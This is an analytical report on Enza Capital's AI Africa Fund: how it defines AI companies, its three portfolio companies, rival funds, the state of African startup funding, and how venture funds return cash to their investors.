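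The term "AI-enabled" excludes few companies. A lender that uses machine learning to score loan applications would qualify, as would a delivery firm that uses it to plan routes. Limited partners who want a purer AI fund could ask for a tighter definition in the contract, such as a minimum share of the money for companies whose main product is AI, but nobody has reported whether any have.

The exclusion is ambiguous too. It presumably applies to companies that train frontier models and not to those that use them, because otherwise the fund could back very few AI startups. It could be a term of the fund's contract, which Enza would normally need its limited partners' consent to change, or just Enza's current preference.

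### Four kinds of AI company

AI companies can be sorted roughly by what they build:

- Frontier model developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train frontier models and charge other people to use them.
- Makers of small specialised models train a model for one job, or for a few languages. Some start from nothing and others adapt an existing model.
- Infrastructure suppliers sell what other companies need to build or run AI, such as computing power, databases or software that divides work between machines.
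- Application companies sell a finished product, such as a bookkeeping assistant. Most of them rent a model from a frontier developer and pay each time they use it.

The exclusion as reported rules out only frontier developers. A company can also be of more than one kind.

### Why a frontier model is out of reach

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put the cost of training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, at about $170 million. Enza's full $60 million target is about 35% of that.

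Newer models probably cost much more. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, the 2026 equivalent of a $170 million run would cost about $980 million, and the $60 million target would cover 6% of it. This extrapolation is crude, but even if the true cost were only a fifth as high, the target would cover less than a third.

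Enza couldn't put the whole fund into one company anyway. Under the hypothetical 15% cap used earlier, it could invest at most $9 million in a single company, less than 1% of the extrapolated cost. Other investors could supply the rest, but then Enza would own very little of the company, and even less after the company raised money for its next model.

The best counterexample is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Its DeepSeek-V3 technical report, published in December 2024, put the cost of training the model at about $5.6 million, which a $60 million fund could afford. But that figure covers only computing for the official training run, at assumed rental prices. It excludes earlier research and failed experiments, and DeepSeek already had experienced staff and plenty of chips. An African startup with $5.6 million might repeat a known recipe, but it would struggle to charge for the result, a general-purpose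 model about as good as those anyone can download for free.

Small models cost much less to train. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × N × D calculations, where N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (small pieces of text or sound) in the training data. A model with 1.7 billion parameters and a generous one trillion tokens would need about 10²² calculations. A modern AI chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second would take about 7,100 hours. At an assumed $3 an hour, the final run would cost around $21,000. Even if the company had to repeat it 20 times, wages and data would probably cost more than the computing.

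### Three AI companies Enza has already backed

Enza invested in at least three AI companies in the months before it launched the fund. allAfrica reported AethexAI's funding round in June 2026. *Satlyt Raises $8m to Run AI on Satellites* (Whitehead, 2026) covered Satlyt's round at the start of October, and *Talent Nation Raises Pre-Seed Funding to Train 1M AI Engineers* (Wakoba, 2026) covered Talent Nation's at the end of that month.

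| | AethexAI | Satlyt | Talent Nation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Voice AI for phone calls | Software for running AI on satellites | Engineers, trained and placed with companies |
| Customers | Businesses in Africa and the Middle East | Satellite operators | Businesses worldwide |
| Round | $3 million pre-seed | $8 million seed | Pre-seed, size undisclosed |
| Enza's role | Joined a round led by 4DX Ventures | Investor, but unclear whether it led | Co-led with LocalGlobe |
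| Kind of company | Small-model maker and application company | Infrastructure supplier | None of the four |

No source attributes any of these investments to the AI Africa Fund, and Enza more likely made them through its older vehicles. Managers sometimes buy shares with other money and transfer them to a new fund later, which is called warehousing. Enza may have done this with Talent Nation, whose round became public nine days before iAfrica reported the fund's launch, but there is no evidence that it did.

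### AethexAI

AethexAI, founded by Mariama Diallo and Ayooluwa Odemuyiwa, makes software that talks to people on the phone. Businesses can use it to handle customer service, collect debts, check identities and persuade new customers to start using a service. The company is also launching tools that let developers build its voice technology into their own products.

It built its own voice models, called Kora, and the software that coordinates them during a call, rather than renting existing models. It gave latency (the delay before the system responds), cost and language as its reasons, according to a Daba Finance article carried by allAfrica.

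Latency matters more in a phone call than in a text chat. People in conversation usually leave only about a fifth of a second between turns, so they notice a slow answer. A voice system typically turns the caller's speech into text, works out a reply and turns the reply back into speech. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip to a data centre 7,000 kilometres away takes at least 0.07 seconds. If each of the three steps needs its own round trip, the caller waits at least 0.21 seconds, plus the time the models take to run. A small model can run on cheaper machines closer to the caller, and it usually answers faster.

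The cost argument is stronger in Africa than in richer countries because the people the software replaces earn less. Suppose a call-centre agent costs $300 a month, works 160 hours and spends half that time talking to customers. Each minute of conversation then costs the employer about 6 cents. A voice system that costs 10 cents a minute would save money in London, but it would cost more than this agent.

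AethexAI says it handles more than 17,000 calls a day. If the average call lasts three minutes, renting models at an invented price of 10 cents a minute would cost about $1.9 million a year, well over half of what the company raised. At 2 cents a minute, also an invented price, it would cost about $370,000. AethexAI's real costs are not public, but these examples show why a company with this many calls might want its own models.

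AethexAI's Kora models have to handle callers who use local dialects of English, French and Arabic, speak informally, and switch languages mid-sentence. AethexAI trained them on anonymised call-centre recordings and radio audio, and university students annotated some of the data. The models have between 300 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The largest, which is the size used in the training calculation above, is about 1/240 the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

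All this makes a good case for building small models, but it doesn't show that Kora is any good. The call volume shows that some customers find it useful, but AethexAI doesn't appear to have published results comparing its error rates or response times with those of rivals such as ElevenLabs and Deepgram. Its backers include individual AI researchers from Anthropic, who should be able to judge the technology better than most investors, though they may have invested just because they liked the founders.

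### Satlyt

Satlyt's software lets a satellite process data in orbit. A satellite that photographs the sea, for example, could use an onboard AI model to find ships and send down only the images that show them. This saves time and transmission capacity, since a satellite can usually send large amounts of data only while in contact with a ground station. Antler's *Satlyt*, a company profile on an investor's job board, also describes a network that would let several spacecraft share computing work.

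Satlyt charges satellite operators a licence fee for each satellite and a monthly fee for the work its software runs, according to VC4A. Operators can then sell computing time on their satellites to others, which is why *Kenyan-American Satlyt Gets $8M for AI Data Centers in Space* (Bwire, 2026) describes the product as turning satellites into virtual data centres.

Satlyt's business is at an early stage. Nexithon Technologies' *Orbital Compute Has Two Business Models. Only One Has a P&L* (2026) reports that pilot projects start at $5,000 and that Satlyt's software is on three spacecraft, none of which it owns. At that price, 200 pilots would bring in $1 million, so Satlyt needs many of them to become larger contracts. On 30 October, Satlyt announced that it had tested its task-planning software on hardware in orbit. The test used one real computer and three simulated ones. Nexithon Technologies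 points out that the test showed the software can plan tasks in orbit, but not that it can route work between several spacecraft, the more ambitious part of the product.

Satlyt's competitors have far more money. Cowboy Space, which is designing a rocket stage that would stay in orbit as a data centre, raised $275 million at a $2 billion valuation. Starcloud is reportedly worth $2.3 billion. These companies plan to own the hardware, which is hard to build because computers in orbit need a lot of power and are difficult to cool. A Google prototype with four AI chips can run only one of them at a time, for about 20 minutes. Satlyt avoids these problems by selling only software. If the hardware companies succeed, they could become its customers, but they could also write the software themselves, and Satlyt could do little to stop them.

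Satlyt also shows how loosely investors use the word "African". Antler lists the company in San Francisco, while VC4A lists it in Nairobi, where it has engineers. Its customers could be anywhere. If the AI Africa Fund can back companies like this, "across Africa" may refer to where founders come from or where engineers work, and Enza would have many more companies to choose from.

### Talent Nation

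Talent Nation trains engineers, certifies them and places them with businesses that want to build and run their own AI systems. Its clients include IHS Towers, which owns telecoms towers. Talent Nation aims to train and deploy one million AI engineers from Africa over ten years.

Applicants take an online test and then attend trials in person. Those who are already good enough can go straight to work with a client, and the others first train for three, six or 12 months. Trainees pay nothing upfront. The company plans to cover the cost with client fees and contributions from graduates once they have jobs. Whether this is a good deal for graduates depends heavily on how much they contribute and for how long, but Wakoba gives no figures.

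Talent Nation is very far from its goal of one million engineers. Over 18 months, it received more than 63,000 applications and enrolled about 1,400 people across nine campuses. That is roughly 930 people a year, while the goal requires an average of 100,000. If it kept admitting 2.2% of applicants, it would also need about 45 million applications. It would have to lower its standards, find much better applicants, or miss the target. Missing the target seems by far the most likely, though the business could still do well with 20,000 engineers.

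The founders' record is a better reason to invest. Iyinoluwa Aboyeji, the executive chairman, co-founded the payments company Flutterwave and Andela, which also trained African software developers and placed them with foreign companies. Kesiah Valkin, the chief executive, co-founded the London coding school 01 Founders. John Lazar said Enza invested partly because of the founders' ability to spot engineering talent.

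Andela's $1.5 billion valuation in 2021 is an encouraging precedent for Talent Nation. But in 2019, after Aboyeji had left, Andela cut about 400 junior developers because clients wanted more experienced people, and it moved away from training beginners. Talent Nation could run into the same problem, perhaps sooner, now that AI models can write much of the code that junior engineers used to write. It argues that companies will need more people to check that code, test it and connect it to their other systems. That may be true for several years, but Talent Nation's ten-year plan depends on it staying true for longer.

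Talent Nation doesn't really fit any of the four senses of "AI company". It sells people's work, so it has to train and place more engineers to earn more, whereas a software company can often add customers at little extra cost. A strict reading of the AI Africa Fund's mandate would exclude it, because "AI-enabled" normally describes a company that uses AI to deliver its product, though a loose reading would include it. According to Wakoba, Enza reasons that constraints in Africa can produce globally competitive technology businesses if those businesses can find the engineers. By that reasoning, Talent Nation could also help Enza's other portfolio companies hire.

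### Dependence on foreign suppliers

African companies that build only on foreign models depend on suppliers that can raise prices, withdraw an old model that a product relies on, or stop serving a country. Some governments want to avoid this dependence. Morocco plans a 2.5 billion dirham ($256 million) startup fund as part of an effort to develop AI at home instead of importing it (Whitehead, 2026, *Morocco Plans $256m Fund for AI Startups*).

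This is a risk for the companies Enza backs but a weak argument against the exclusion. A fund with $60 million can't create an African rival to OpenAI, whatever its mandate. Even Morocco's fund, which is more than four times as large, would cover only about a quarter of the extrapolated cost of one frontier training run.

Companies can protect themselves by using open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. A supplier can't switch off a copy that a company has downloaded, though some licences limit how the company may use it. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral release such models. A startup may still prefer to rent a better model, but if it can move to an open one within a few weeks, its supplier has less room to raise prices.

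Open weights don't completely remove the dependence, since somebody still has to run the model. London Business School's *AI for Africa*, a report on a roundtable, notes that computing power is expensive on the continent and that electricity and internet connections are uneven. Many startups would therefore run an open model on a foreign company's cloud. But changing cloud provider is much easier than replacing a model that nobody else offers.

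Suppliers also have reason to help, because they gain when companies that use their models grow. *Novastar joins Google AI Lab to back African startup founders* (Kareem, 2026) reports that Google's AI Futures Fund has partnered with Novastar Ventures, another investor in African companies, on a Google lab for applied AI in Africa. Suppliers also gain when companies find it hard to leave, so founders should be a little wary of free computing credits that tie them to one supplier.

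### Products that suppliers can copy

An application company has a more basic problem if its product is little more than a set of instructions to someone else's model. A startup that summarises contracts, for example, could lose most of its customers when a general-purpose chatbot adds the same feature at no extra charge. This seems to be the most serious objection to a fund that invests mostly in applications, because open-weight models make the problem worse by being as cheap for competitors as for the startup.

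The companies that survive will probably be those that have something a model developer can't easily get, such as a banking licence, private data, or a connection to systems that customers would struggle to replace. AethexAI has some of these advantages. It is forming partnerships with local telecoms providers and sending engineers to work with its clients, slow work that a large foreign company may not bother with. But if voice AI in Africa becomes a big market, a company like ElevenLabs could pay for recordings and hire local engineers too. AethexAI's head start may be enough if it signs up the largest banks and phone companies first.

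Before it invests, Enza could ask what would happen to a startup's sales if its supplier launched the same product next month at half the price. A company that would lose most of its customers is a poor investment, even if it is growing quickly.

### African languages

London Business School also lists poor support for many African languages in mainstream models as a constraint. In *IrokoBench*, Adelani and colleagues tested language models on questions that people had translated into 17 African languages, and found that the models did much worse in them than in English or French. The best open model, Google's Gemma 2 27B, scored 63% as high as OpenAI's GPT-4o. These models date from 2024, and newer ones are likely to be better. But the result casts doubt on the idea that startups can simply switch to open weights, because performance may drop most in the languages their customers speak.

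Small models can fill some of the gap. InkubaLM, which the South African company Lelapa AI released in 2024, has 0.4 billion parameters and covers Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, isiZulu and isiXhosa. Its developers found that it did better than many larger models at judging whether a text was positive or negative. This is modest evidence, because recognising sentiment is much easier than handling a complaint about a missing payment, but it suggests that well-chosen data can make up for size on narrow tasks.

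Kora is only a partial answer. allAfrica lists its languages as regional forms of English, French and Arabic, which probably suit the banks and phone companies that AethexAI sells to but don't help a farmer who speaks only Hausa. Many African languages have few recordings or written texts to train on, and their speakers are often too poor to attract a venture fund. Public money for collecting data would help these speakers more than a $60 million fund that has to make a profit.

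For Enza, weak language coverage is also an opportunity. A startup with good data in a neglected language can sell something the large developers lack. But the fund could easily take ten years to sell its shares, and the large developers may catch up before then.

### Costs in dollars and revenue in local money

Model suppliers and cloud companies usually charge in dollars, while most African customers pay in their own currency. Suppose a Nigerian startup earns naira worth $100 from a customer and spends $30 of it on renting an AI model. The naira lost about 70% of its dollar value between mid-2023 and the end of 2024. After another fall like that, the same payment would be worth $30, just enough to cover the model. The startup could raise its prices, but its customers would be poorer in dollar terms too.

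Falling model prices make this less worrying. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024. No African currency fell nearly as fast. But startups tend to move to newer models and use more tokens per task, so their bills may not fall much.

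Running a small model lowers a startup's dollar costs but doesn't eliminate them, because the chips are imported or rented from abroad. A startup can also look for customers who pay in dollars. Satlyt and Talent Nation sell outside Africa, so they should be less exposed to a weaker local currency than a company that depends on Kenyan or Nigerian shoppers. If Talent Nation pays its engineers in local currency and its foreign clients in effect pay in dollars, a fall in the local currency would help it.

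The fund reports its size in dollars, so a company whose local revenue doubles while the local currency loses half its value against the dollar is no closer to repaying the limited partners. This gives Enza a reason to favour exporters, even though they may do less for African customers.

### How Atlantica Ventures has invested

Atlantica Ventures, another investor in African startups, has taken a narrower approach. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Atlantica Ventures Has Backed Four African AI Infrastructure Startups in 18 Months* that the firm led or co-led rounds over that period for four African or Africa-linked companies that build AI infrastructure and do not make models.

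An infrastructure supplier can do well whichever AI model becomes dominant, and it can sell to developers worldwide, which reduces both supplier dependence and currency risk. But it has to compete with large cloud companies and free open-source software, and being close to African customers gives it little advantage. An application company like AethexAI has a smaller market and customers with less money, but foreign competitors know less about those customers.

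Of Enza's three companies, only Satlyt is an infrastructure supplier. AethexAI builds models, which none of Atlantica's four do. Enza has also led rounds less consistently than Atlantica. It co-led Talent Nation's round but joined AethexAI's as a participant, with 4DX Ventures leading. It is hard to infer a strategy from so few investments, and the AI Africa Fund may well have a different one. But these investments do suggest that Enza defines "AI company" quite broadly and doesn't object to startups training their own models as long as the models are small.

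## Who else is funding African AI companies

African startups raised about $1.36 billion in the first half of 2026, and only 190 of them raised $100,000 or more. Both figures come from Cuvellier Giacomelli's Africa: The Big Deal, a dataset of announced funding that counts equity (money paid for shares), debt and grants, but not exits. *African start-up funding holds steady YoY in H1 2026* (Cuvellier Giacomelli, 2026) put equity at about $900 million and debt at about $450 million.

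Equity funding is the better comparison for Enza, because young AI companies may own little besides laptops and code and can rarely borrow much. Launch Base Africa's *Seven Brutal Truths About African Tech Startup Funding in H1 2026* found that electric-transport companies, by contrast, had borrowed against motorcycles, batteries, vehicles or money their customers owed them.

Equity funding came to about $1.9 billion in 2025, according to NTU (2026), the Singapore university that publishes Cuvellier Giacomelli's reviews. Enza's $21 million is about 1.1% of that, and its $60 million target is 3.2%. These percentages overstate the fund's share of annual funding because it will invest its money over several years. If it reached its target, had $48 million left after fees and invested that over five years, it would invest about $9.6 million a year, or 0.5% of the 2025 total.

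### A market that depends on a few deals

At the end of May, equity funding was running 48% below the previous year. Then Spiro, which makes electric motorcycles and runs battery-swapping stations, raised $270 million in June, and the first half ended only slightly down. In July, startups raised $25 million in equity, the lowest monthly figure since April 2019, according to *July 2026* (Max, 2026), one of the dataset's newsletters. That was slightly more than Enza's $21 million first close.

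The vehicle company Moove raised a $250 million round in August. By the end of September, equity funding had reached $1.5 billion, up 23% from the same months of 2025 (EconoTimes, 2026). If Moove's round was all equity, it accounts for nearly all of the increase. Total funding including debt was $2.16 billion, down 4%, and the number of companies raising at least $100,000 had fallen from 381 to 311.

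Other trackers report different totals for the first half of the year. Launch Base Africa counted $1.21 billion, and TechCabal Insights' *$1.44 billion raised in the first half of 2026* (2026) counted slightly more than The Big Deal. The research firm Briter counted $3.3 billion, according to *Africa's Startup Spring* (2026), largely because it included $950 million for the drone delivery company Zipline and a $330 million debt package for the fintech company Optasia. Briter's definition is broad, and its *Africa Venture Pulse* (2026) shows that companies incorporated mainly outside Africa raised half of the money.

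TechCabal Insights has since counted $3.02 billion in funding for January to October, up 14.2% from a year earlier, according to allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026). Its map shows $410,000 of that in Tunisia.

The split between countries also depends on how a tracker classifies companies. In The Big Deal's figures for the first half, Egypt raised $327 million, Nigeria $254 million, Kenya $126 million and South Africa $83 million. Together they took 58% of the total, down from 82% in 2025. The dataset assigns Spiro to Benin, where it was founded, but a reader commenting on *H1 2026* (Max, 2026) objected that most of its staff and its largest market are in Kenya. Counting Spiro's $327 million under Kenya would make Kenya the country with the most funding and return the four countries' share to 82%.

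### How much goes to AI

None of these trackers appears to publish a figure for AI. The nearest category in The Big Deal's review is "deeptech", which raised $47 million in the first half, about 3.5% of the total. That figure probably excludes most AI-enabled businesses, since a lender that uses machine learning would count as fintech.

The AI share could be 3% or well over 10%, depending on how loosely "AI company" is defined. Optasia, for example, describes itself as both an AI and a fintech company, and its debt package alone was a tenth of Briter's total.

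### Rival funds

Enza has at least two possible rivals with funds only for AI, and several general funds can also back AI companies.

| Fund | AI only? | Money raised | Money sought | Stage and focus | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enza AI Africa Fund | Yes | About $21 million | $60 million | AI and AI-enabled businesses; stage undisclosed | First close, November 2026 |
| Mediterrania Capital | Yes | Unclear | €50 million (about $55 million), raised or sought | AI startups across Africa | Announced November 2026 |
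| LLH Capital | Yes | None reported | $200 million | AI-focused companies across Africa | Planned, November 2025 |
| LoftyInc Alpha Fund | No | Over $60 million | Complete | Seed to Series A; finance, commerce, logistics, software | Final close, December 2026 |
| Nclude Fund | No | Over $112 million | Complete | Seed to Series C; mainly fintech, some AI | Final close, October 2026 |
| Catalyst Fund | No | $30 million | $40 million | Climate technology startups | Second close, July 2026 |

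Mediterrania Capital Partners' $55 million fund for African AI startups is its first venture fund. The firm works in private equity, which usually means buying into established companies. Whitehead (2026) reported the fund's size in *Mediterrania Capital Enters Venture With $55m Fund for African AI Startups* but did not make clear whether investors had already committed the money.

LLH Capital belongs to Romeo Kumalo, a former executive at the phone company Vodacom and an early backer of Optasia. Bloomberg's *Ex-Vodacom Executive Eyes $200 Million AI Fund Post Optasia Exit* (2025) reported the firm's plan for a $200 million AI fund the day after Optasia listed its shares. The firm had just profited from an AI investment, so it was a good time to announce the fund. But a plan from November 2025 is weak evidence that founders can get any of this money now.

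The three AI funds have a combined nominal size of about $315 million, but only Enza's $21 million, or 7%, is clearly committed. If Mediterrania has already raised its €50 million, the committed share is about 24%. The three general funds have raised more than $200 million combined, so a founder with an AI product would be wise to approach general funds too.

It is hard to say how much of the general funding will reach African AI companies. Nclude has backed Kera, an AI health company operating in Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire, but also Accord Partners, which will apply AI to accounting, starting in Saudi Arabia. According to Nclude's press release, published by Wamda, 30% of its mandate is for investments outside Egypt, and Middle Eastern companies compete for that share too. *Catalyst Fund nears $40 million target with second close* (Kareem, 2026) reports on the progress of Catalyst Fund, which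 would presumably require an AI company to work on climate.

These funds also give some idea of how long Enza's fundraising could take. LoftyInc had $43 million at its first close in March 2025 and took another 21 months to add about $17 million, allAfrica reported. At that pace, Enza would need about four years to raise its remaining $39 million. That estimate is somewhat pessimistic, since LoftyInc was already close to its final size and may not have been in a hurry. Nclude added only about $7 million at its final close, after reaching $105 million, according to allAfrica.

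The *Q2 2026 African Private Capital Report* from AVCA, the industry association for African private investment, counted 13 final closes across all types of private funds, with an average time to close of 1.8 years, down from 2.7. For venture funds alone, AVCA's *Venture Capital in Africa Report* (2026) seems to put the total of final closes in 2025 at $107 million, down 86%. Enza's target would have been more than half of that total. Venture fundraising has since improved, with 2026 final closes by LoftyInc, Nclude, First Circle and the South African firm Stocks & Strauss totaling more than $220 million.

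### Money from outside these funds

Google's partnership with Novastar on its Africa Applied AI Lab offers another route to funding. Novastar will work with other venture firms to find and support startups building AI products, as Kareem reported in July. A place in the lab could lead to investment but doesn't guarantee it. Google hasn't said publicly how much money African startups will receive through the lab.

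Startups can also raise small sums from people who know the founders or the industry. For example, the investors in AethexAI, the voice company that Enza backed, included telecoms executives, the American student-led Dorm Room Fund and a fund connected to Stanford's business school, according to IntelliNews' *Mega-deals, debt financing and M&A drive African startup funding to $1.44bn*.

Founders without such connections are turning to other sources. *African Startup Funding Hits $2.1 Billion in 2026* (2026) reported that early-stage founders were relying more on government grants, fellowships and small investments from the cryptocurrency world. Grants let founders keep all their shares, but they are usually too small to pay engineers for several years.

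### Who supplies the capital

Each kind of limited partner wants something slightly different from a fund.

Development finance institutions are the obvious source of money for an African fund. Seven of them back LoftyInc, including the International Finance Corporation (part of the World Bank Group), the Dutch institution FMO and France's Proparco. Because they have a public mandate, they generally require the funds they back to report on things like jobs created, follow environmental and social rules, and avoid certain industries. This takes staff time, which is harder for a small firm to spare.

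National agencies and universities tend to invest for narrower purposes. Egypt's agency for small businesses invested in LoftyInc's fund, presumably hoping that some of the money will go to Egyptian companies. Stocks & Strauss raised about $24 million from four South African universities, a state technology agency, the insurer Sanlam, a philanthropy and others, according to allAfrica. In return, its fund backs startups linked to local universities and their alumni. This kind of money can be easier to raise if the fund fits the investor's purpose, but Enza's fund is meant for the whole continent, so it would have trouble accepting many such conditions.

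Pension funds have far more money but have put very little of it into private companies. Private equity made up only 1% of Nigerian pension assets in September 2025, according to Serrari Group's *Africa Private & Institutional Capital*. Pension managers have to pay retirees on time, but a venture fund may return nothing for a decade. They also have little reason to spend weeks studying a $60 million fund in which they could hold only a few million dollars. Ghana's Ci Gaba Fund of Funds addresses this by pooling pension money and choosing venture funds on the pensions' behalf. It has already invested in LoftyInc, so it is the sort of investor Enza might approach.

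Family offices and rich individuals can decide much faster, since only one person may need to agree. Some want to meet founders or invest directly in the best companies alongside the fund. Some foundations invest their endowments purely for profit, while others accept a lower return if a fund serves their charitable aims.

African companies and development finance institutions have become more important startup investors. Semafor's *Venture capital funding for African startups is 'stabilizing'* (2026) reported that African investors supplied 45% of startup funding in 2025, up from an average of 23% in the previous three years, with those two groups in the lead. Companies that invest in startups usually want something besides a return, such as an early look at a technology or a future customer.

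Enza's earlier funds seem to have had no backing from development finance institutions. Afrikan Heroes' *How Enza Capital Plans to Invest Its New $58 Million Fund* described Enza as one of the largest African funds without traditional institutional investors of this kind. The description probably came from Enza, but it matches the investor types that other outlets listed. Afrikan Heroes also lists the founding partners as investors. Enza expected development finance institutions, endowments and pension funds to play a larger part later.

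It is not known whether that has happened with the AI Africa Fund. Enza could have raised the $21 million from the same families and funds as before, and a modest first close is perhaps to be expected without a large institution. But a single development finance institution could also have supplied much of the money. These institutions often publish their investments, so the answer may appear on one of their websites before Enza discloses it.

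### Where money is short

Whitehead (2026), in *Africa Has More AI Founders and Fewer First Cheques*, places the funding shortage at the very start of a company's life, while LoftyInc's Bello places it later, between seed and Series A. It is also possible that money is available but good businesses are scarce.

The Big Deal's count gives some support to Whitehead. The number of startups raising between $100,000 and $1 million fell from 179 in the second half of 2025 to 100 in the first half of 2026, a drop of 44%. The figures for January to September, which avoid comparing different parts of the year, are less alarming. The second row here comes from subtracting the smaller rounds from the total:

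| Amount raised by each company | January–September 2025 | January–September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 to $1 million | 220 companies | 171 companies | −22% |
| More than $1 million | 161 companies | 140 companies | −13% |

Both groups shrank, and the group of smaller rounds shrank faster. The dataset excludes anything under $100,000, so it can't show what happened to the smallest first cheques. The data, including the figures Whitehead cites, also cover startups of every kind, so AI founders could be doing better or worse than other founders.

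The gap Bello describes could be just as real, because the second row of the table includes giants like Moove and Spiro, whose success doesn't help a company trying to raise $3 million. Cuvellier Giacomelli points out that the two shortages also affect each other over time, since companies that raise less than $1 million today are the ones that will look for Series A money in a few years. If fewer of them get started, competition for Series A money may ease, but only because fewer companies will be seeking it.

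A shortage of good businesses would produce the same falling numbers as a shortage of money. Share prices would help distinguish the two, since investors should bid prices up if good companies are scarce, and founders should have to accept lower prices if money is scarce. The size of a typical deal is a poor substitute, and the trackers disagree on whether it is rising or falling. Launch Base Africa found that the median deal fell from $4.65 million to $2.65 million in a year, while Briter found that it rose from $500,000 to $1.7 million. Briter attributes the rise to more large deals, though losing many small ones would also raise the median.

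Investors' own accounts suggest that they are at least part of the problem. *African Startup Funding Shifts Toward Later-stage Startups* (2026) reported that pressure from limited partners had shifted fund managers from seed and Series A companies to ones with steady revenue. Some were considering buying shares from existing investors instead of backing new startups. These changes would reduce early funding even if the quality of startups had not fallen. A partner at KPMG similarly said that investors had become much more selective and that younger companies were struggling.

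The few AI companies with public figures don't appear short of money. AethexAI raised $3 million in its pre-seed round, more than Launch Base Africa's median for deals of all stages, and Satlyt raised $8 million in its seed round. But these are the companies that succeeded in raising money, and both have strong American connections. A founder in Kano or Kampala with an equally good product may find it much harder to get a meeting with investors.

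There is fairly good evidence that African startups in general are short of early money, but very little about AI startups in particular. Enza may not do much for founders looking for a first $100,000, because its older vehicles usually make first investments of $500,000 to $2 million, which suits companies that have already raised some money elsewhere. Even if it reaches its target size, the AI fund might back only about five new companies a year.

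A shortage of other investors could help Enza at first, because it would face less competition and might pay less for its stakes. The shortage would become a problem a year or two later, when the companies it had backed needed another investor to lead their next round.

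## How African venture funds pay investors back

A later funding round can keep a startup operating and raise the reported value of its shares, but the fund's limited partners get money only when the fund sells its stake.

### How shares become cash

A fund can sell its shares in a startup through an acquisition, a stock market listing or a resale to another investor. After a listing, it often has to wait about six months to sell because of a lock-up, an agreement by existing shareholders not to sell during that period. In a resale, also called a secondary sale, the startup stays private.

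An acquisition doesn't always produce cash for investors. When the payments company Flutterwave bought Mono, a Nigerian open-banking company, in the first half of 2026, it paid entirely in its own shares. Cuvellier Giacomelli puts the reported value at $25 million to $40 million. Mono's investors swapped shares in one private company for shares in another, so they need a second exit to get cash.

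Later investors also usually negotiate a liquidation preference, the right to take their money back before earlier shareholders receive anything. Suppose a fund pays $1 million for 20% of a startup, and a new investor then puts in $5 million for 20%, diluting the fund's stake to 16%. That price values the company at $25 million, so the fund's stake is worth $4 million on paper. If the company later sells for only $8 million, the new investor takes $5 million and the other shareholders split the remaining $3 million, of which the fund gets $600,000.

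### Paper value and cash

After the second round in that example, the fund could have reported a fourfold gain, although nobody had offered to buy its shares. Investors call this a markup. Holocene, a Southern African climate fund, reported after 18 months that its portfolio was worth twice what it had invested, according to allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026). The valuation may be fair, but Holocene's limited partners can't spend it.

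The usual measure of cash is DPI, or distributions to paid-in capital. It divides the cash that limited partners have received by the cash they have paid in, so a DPI of 1 means they have their money back. A second ratio, TVPI (total value to paid-in capital), also counts the estimated value of shares the fund still holds. In this invented example, TVPI doubles while DPI barely moves:

| | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 |
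|---|---|---|---|
| Paid in by limited partners | $10 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cash distributed so far | $0 | $0 | $1 million |
| Reported value of remaining shares | $10 million | $30 million | $39 million |
| DPI | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| TVPI | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Reported values can be well above what a buyer will pay. Ethos Capital, an investment company listed in Johannesburg, valued a group of its holdings at R881 million in late 2025. According to the company's *Optasia listing, exchangeable bonds unbundling, offer for residual assets* (2025), a South African financial institution offered R626 million for them, 29% less. The company's *Unaudited interim financial results for the period ended 31 December 2025* (2026) gives the final price as R640 million. If the fund in the table sold its remaining shares at a similar discount, it would end with about 1.5 times its investors'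 money instead of twice.

Valuations can also be too low. Ethos Capital also owned part of Optasia, which listed at a price about 17% above the value Ethos Capital had given its stake that June.

### Launch Africa's first payout

Launch Africa Ventures, which makes small early investments across the continent, announced in June 2026 that it had paid about $2.5 million to investors in its first fund after 11 exits. *Launch Africa Ventures makes first exits; tweaks strategy for Fund II* (Jackson, 2024) gives the fund's size as $36.3 million. If investors have paid in the full amount, the fund's DPI is 2.5 ÷ 36.3, or about 0.07. Someone who put in $100,000 would have received about $7,000, roughly six years after the firm launched.

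Launch Africa Ventures reported that its best exit returned five times the investment and that several returned more than double. But the fund's stakes were small. It invested $31 million in 133 companies, an average of $233,000 each, according to Stanford Seed (2024). The payout averaged about $227,000 per exit, partly because six of the 11 exits were only partial sales, according to Launch Base Africa's *The VC Waiting Game* (2026).

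At that rate, the fund would need about 149 more exits to return the remaining $33.8 million. It has at most 128 companies left, so it will need a few much larger exits.

One investment earned Oui Capital, a Lagos firm, enough to repay its entire first fund, according to Launch Base Africa. Oui put $150,000 into the Nigerian fintech Moniepoint and later sold some of its shares for $8 million, about 53 times what it had invested. Because this was a resale of shares, Oui didn't have to wait for anyone to buy or list the whole company.

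Launch Africa compared itself with "global" funds from 2020, half of which had returned nothing to investors. Those figures are Carta's data on American funds, and having paid out anything is a weak test of performance. Still, the data show that a DPI close to zero is common for funds of this age.

The firm's own expectations are a tougher standard. Zachariah George, its managing partner, told Stanford Seed's podcast in 2024 that a limited partner could make "two times your money over five years." The first fund has returned far less than that in cash, not counting the value of the shares it still holds. Its DPI also excludes any profit limited partners make on the almost $20 million they invested directly in more than 50 of its companies, without paying fees or carry.

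### Who gained from Optasia's listing

Optasia provides the technology for airtime advances and very small loans to mobile phone users, and uses AI to decide who gets credit. It listed in Johannesburg on 4 November 2025 at R19 a share, which valued the company at R23.5 billion (Optasia, 2025). The share price rose on the first morning, taking the value to R24.3 billion ($1.4 billion), according to Bloomberg's *AI Fintech Optasia Climbs in JSE Debut, Eyes Asia Expansion* (2025).

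Most of the money from Optasia's listing went to existing shareholders. They sold 273.9 million shares, while the company issued 68.5 million new ones, according to Launch Base Africa's *Going Public Cost Africa-Focused Fintech Optasia Over $23M* (2026). At the listing price, the sellers received about $300 million and Optasia about $75 million. The banking group FirstRand separately bought 20.1% of the company from existing holders.

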